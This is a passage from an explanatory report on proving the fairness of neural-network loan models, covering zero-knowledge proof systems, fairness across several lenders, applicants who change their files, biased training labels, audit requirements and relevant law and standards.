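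| System | Property proved | Largest network | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Individual fairness around one person | About 130 parameters | 1.2–4.9 minutes |
| PANDA | Robustness around one input | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8–5.6 minutes |
| FairZK | Bound on the gap between groups' average outcomes | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |

Almost all of PANDA's tests are about robustness, but one is a fairness query on a FairProof network. On that query, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof, although its proof was larger (4 megabytes). A bank could use PANDA for fairness by proving the same decision twice, once with the applicant recorded as a woman and once as a man. This also avoids FairProof's gap, because each PANDA proof specifies the decision it covers.

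PANDA's timings leave out the zero-knowledge part of the cryptography, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add only a small constant factor. A more serious limitation is that the proof applies to rounded numbers, while banks normally run networks with more precise numbers. Running the rounded network would remove only part of the difference, because PANDA also rounds the bounds. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of this rounding but didn't prove a limit on it. In the fairness query, which used coarser rounding than the other tests, the result differed from the exact calculation by 12.6%.

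Part of FairZK could help prove individual fairness, though FairZK itself doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues developed a fast zero-knowledge proof of a weight matrix's spectral norm (the most it can stretch distances). If every layer of a bank's network has a norm of at most 1, the bank could use this to prove metric fairness for every possible applicant at once. For each applicant, it would then only need to prove that the committed network computed her score. Such proofs already work for much larger models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters computed one answer.

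None of these systems shows that the bank entered the right data. If the bank adds credit agency records to an application, the applicant has to see and confirm them, or the proof may be about someone else's file. The bank also has to make its commitment public, since otherwise it could give different customers different commitments.

### When several fair lenders judge the same people

Even if every lender uses a certified model, the market as a whole can be unfair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, explain this with college admissions and mention credit and home loans as similar cases, because one approval is usually what matters. If lenders decide independently and approve an applicant with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, her chance of getting at least one loan is

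1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose Anna and Ben are at distance 0.1, and each lender approves Anna with probability 10% and Ben with probability 20%. Every lender satisfies metric fairness, which allows a gap of 10 percentage points at this distance. The table shows what happens when both apply to several lenders.

| Lenders | Anna gets a loan | Ben gets a loan | Gap in percentage points |
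|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 36.0% | 17.0 |
| 6 | 46.9% | 73.8% | 26.9 |
| 22 | 90.2% | 99.3% | 9.1 |

The gap shrinks again with many lenders because both people become almost certain to get a loan, but few people apply to 22 lenders. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such an example exists for every nontrivial metric, even if everyone applies to the same lenders.

They also describe a safe case. Suppose that everyone has at least a 50% chance of approval from the existing lenders combined, and that this combined chance satisfies metric fairness. A new lender can then join without breaking fairness if it is fair and also approves everyone with a probability of at least 50%. To see why, let α be the probability that all existing lenders refuse someone and β the probability that the new one does. For two people u and v at distance D,

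|α_u β_u − α_v β_v| ≤ β_u · |α_u − α_v| + α_v · |β_u − β_v| ≤ ½D + ½D = D.

The lemma as printed requires only that each existing lender be fair, which isn't enough. If two lenders each approve Anna with a probability of 30% and Ben with 40%, and a third approves them with 50% and 60%, each lender's gap is 10 points. But their chances of getting at least one approval are 75.5% and 85.6%, a gap of 10.1 points. Regardless, the safe case excludes people with poor prospects, for whom a single approval matters most.

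Certificates of unchanged decisions combine better than limits on probabilities. If five lenders each have a valid local certificate for Anna under the same similarity rule, anyone similar to her who applies to the same five lenders would get the same five decisions, and therefore the same number of loans.

Unfairness can also arise when a lender competes with businesses that have nothing to do with credit. Suppose a website has space for one advertisement, and a lender bids for each of two equally suitable people with probability 50%. A grocery service bids for the first person with probability 60% and for the second with probability 20%, and it wins whenever both businesses bid. The first person sees the loan offer with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, although the lender treats them identically.

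Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is for the website to choose an advertiser at random first and then run only that advertiser's classifier. With a coin toss, each person has a 25% chance of seeing the loan offer. The drawback is that the advertising space is left empty more often, since each person's chance of seeing any advertisement falls by 25 percentage points.

A limited budget causes a similar problem. If a bank can make 100 loans and handles applications as they arrive, people who hear about the offer late may get nothing, however well they qualify. The bank can fix this by handling the applications in random order, if it can wait until everyone has applied. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair procedure exists if the bank has to decide immediately, doesn't know how many people will apply, and can't rule out that someone manipulates the order.

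### When applicants change their files

A certificate compares the files people submit, which may differ from the files they started with. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 600, applicants with credit scores of 569 and 570 start one point apart but submit scores 31 points apart, because only the applicant with 570 finds it worthwhile to raise their score to 600. A metric-fairness certificate allows a much larger difference in treatment at 31 points than at one, so it can be valid even though two nearly identical people end up with very different costs and decisions.

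Zuo and Khalili show that drawing the threshold at random from a wide enough distribution also limits the difference in expected costs. They assume that applicants know the threshold when they decide how much to improve, so this fairness, too, exists only before the threshold is drawn.

In an experiment with FICO credit scores, random thresholds lowered the F1 score only from 0.986 to 0.975, while the largest ratio of the difference in two people's approval chances to the distance between them fell from 4.42 to 0.10. But this experiment hardly tests strategic behaviour. Raising a score by d points cost 100d², and a loan was worth 1, so nobody would gain by raising their score more than a tenth of a point, whereas the strictest fairness limit requires spreading the threshold over at least ten points.

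In the Law School experiment, people could raise their grade by up to one full unit. The mildest limit reduced the largest ratio from 3.16 to 0.56 but also lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587. A bank should therefore expect a noticeable loss of accuracy when applicants can change their scores substantially.

### When the training labels were biased

An attribute-swap test can't detect every bias that a model learns from its training labels. Suppose loan officers used to label people with career breaks as bad risks, and most of these people were mothers. A model trained on those labels refuses both women and men who have had career breaks, so it passes the test, just as redlining does.

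Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, test how much a person's outcome depends on a few training labels. They flip up to 0.1% of the labels (one label in small datasets), retrain the network with the same random seed, and check whether the prediction for that person changes. Trying every combination is impossible for large datasets, since 10 labels can be chosen from 10,000 in about 2.7 × 10³³ ways. So they start with the labels that would matter most in a linear regression and the labels of people whose data activate similar units in the network to those the person's data activate.

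The filter they describe selects people whose prediction stays the same when the protected attribute changes, so these people would pass a swap test.

| Dataset | Training labels | Most labels flipped | People tested | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 600 | 1 | 182 | 38 (21%) |
| Compas | 3,702 | 4 | 200 | 27 (14%) |
| Credit card defaults | 18,000 | 18 | 200 | 18 (9%) |
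| Bank | 18,292 | 19 | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Census | 27,132 | 28 | 200 | 44 (22%) |

For German Credit, trying every permitted label found the same 38 people. The other figures are lower limits, because the search may have missed combinations that would change more predictions. For at least seven people in the Census data, flipping one label out of 27,132 was enough to change the prediction.

These results don't show that any of the flipped labels was biased. Some of the predictions may be unstable, and a different random seed might have changed them too. But an applicant whose loan depends on one label has good reason to ask who assigned it, and a fairness certificate doesn't include that information. Other researchers have developed methods to prove that a prediction would stay the same if up to a fixed number of labels were wrong, but Kim and colleagues explain that these methods work for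 simpler models, such as decision trees and linear regression, and don't carry over directly to neural networks.

### What an auditor has to fix in advance

In PANDA, the bank and the person checking the proof must agree beforehand on the input, the size of the permitted changes, the network's architecture and the exact claim. Auditing a loan model requires agreement on more than these four items.

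The similarity rule has to include units. FairProof reports a radius, and a bank could make that radius ten times larger by multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the first layer's weights by ten, without changing any decisions. The auditor should fix the scale of each feature and the smallest acceptable radius. The rule also needs an input domain, such as incomes from $0 to $1 million, and a procedure for applicants outside it. If the certificate covers a population instead of individuals, the auditor must decide how far that population may shift.

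The commitment should cover the data preparation, the weights and the cutoff together, because a change to any of them can change the classifier's decisions. For example, many banks rescale income by the average and spread of their data, and recalculating these figures every year changes the function even if the weights stay the same.

Any retraining requires a new commitment and a new proof, even if the bank has only corrected one label. Certifying each version separately doesn't guarantee that different versions treat similar people alike. The bank could refuse a woman in January, retrain its model, and approve an otherwise identical man in February, even though both models have global certificates. To address this, the auditor could require the bank to rerun recently refused applications on each new model and offer a review to anyone it would now approve.

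The permitted error has to depend on how many certificates the bank will issue. If each one has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 50,000 certificates could include about 50 invalid ones. The auditor should also decide what happens when a proof fails, since the bank could otherwise issue certificates to the people it treats fairly and say nothing to the rest.

### What law and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This wording fits a statistical audit, and neither article requires a proof that covers every possible applicant.

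Article 43 of the Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider specified in the original assessment. A planned update changes the weights, so it would invalidate a fairness proof even where the law requires no new assessment.

In the United States, Regulation B forbids lenders from considering an applicant's race or sex, with some exceptions. To help comply, a lender can leave race and sex out of its model's inputs, which guarantees attribute-swap fairness but no broader form of fairness.

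ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the technical standard closest to the proofs described here. It explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. An auditor could adapt it to local fairness by replacing the set of slightly altered inputs with the applicant's similarity set.
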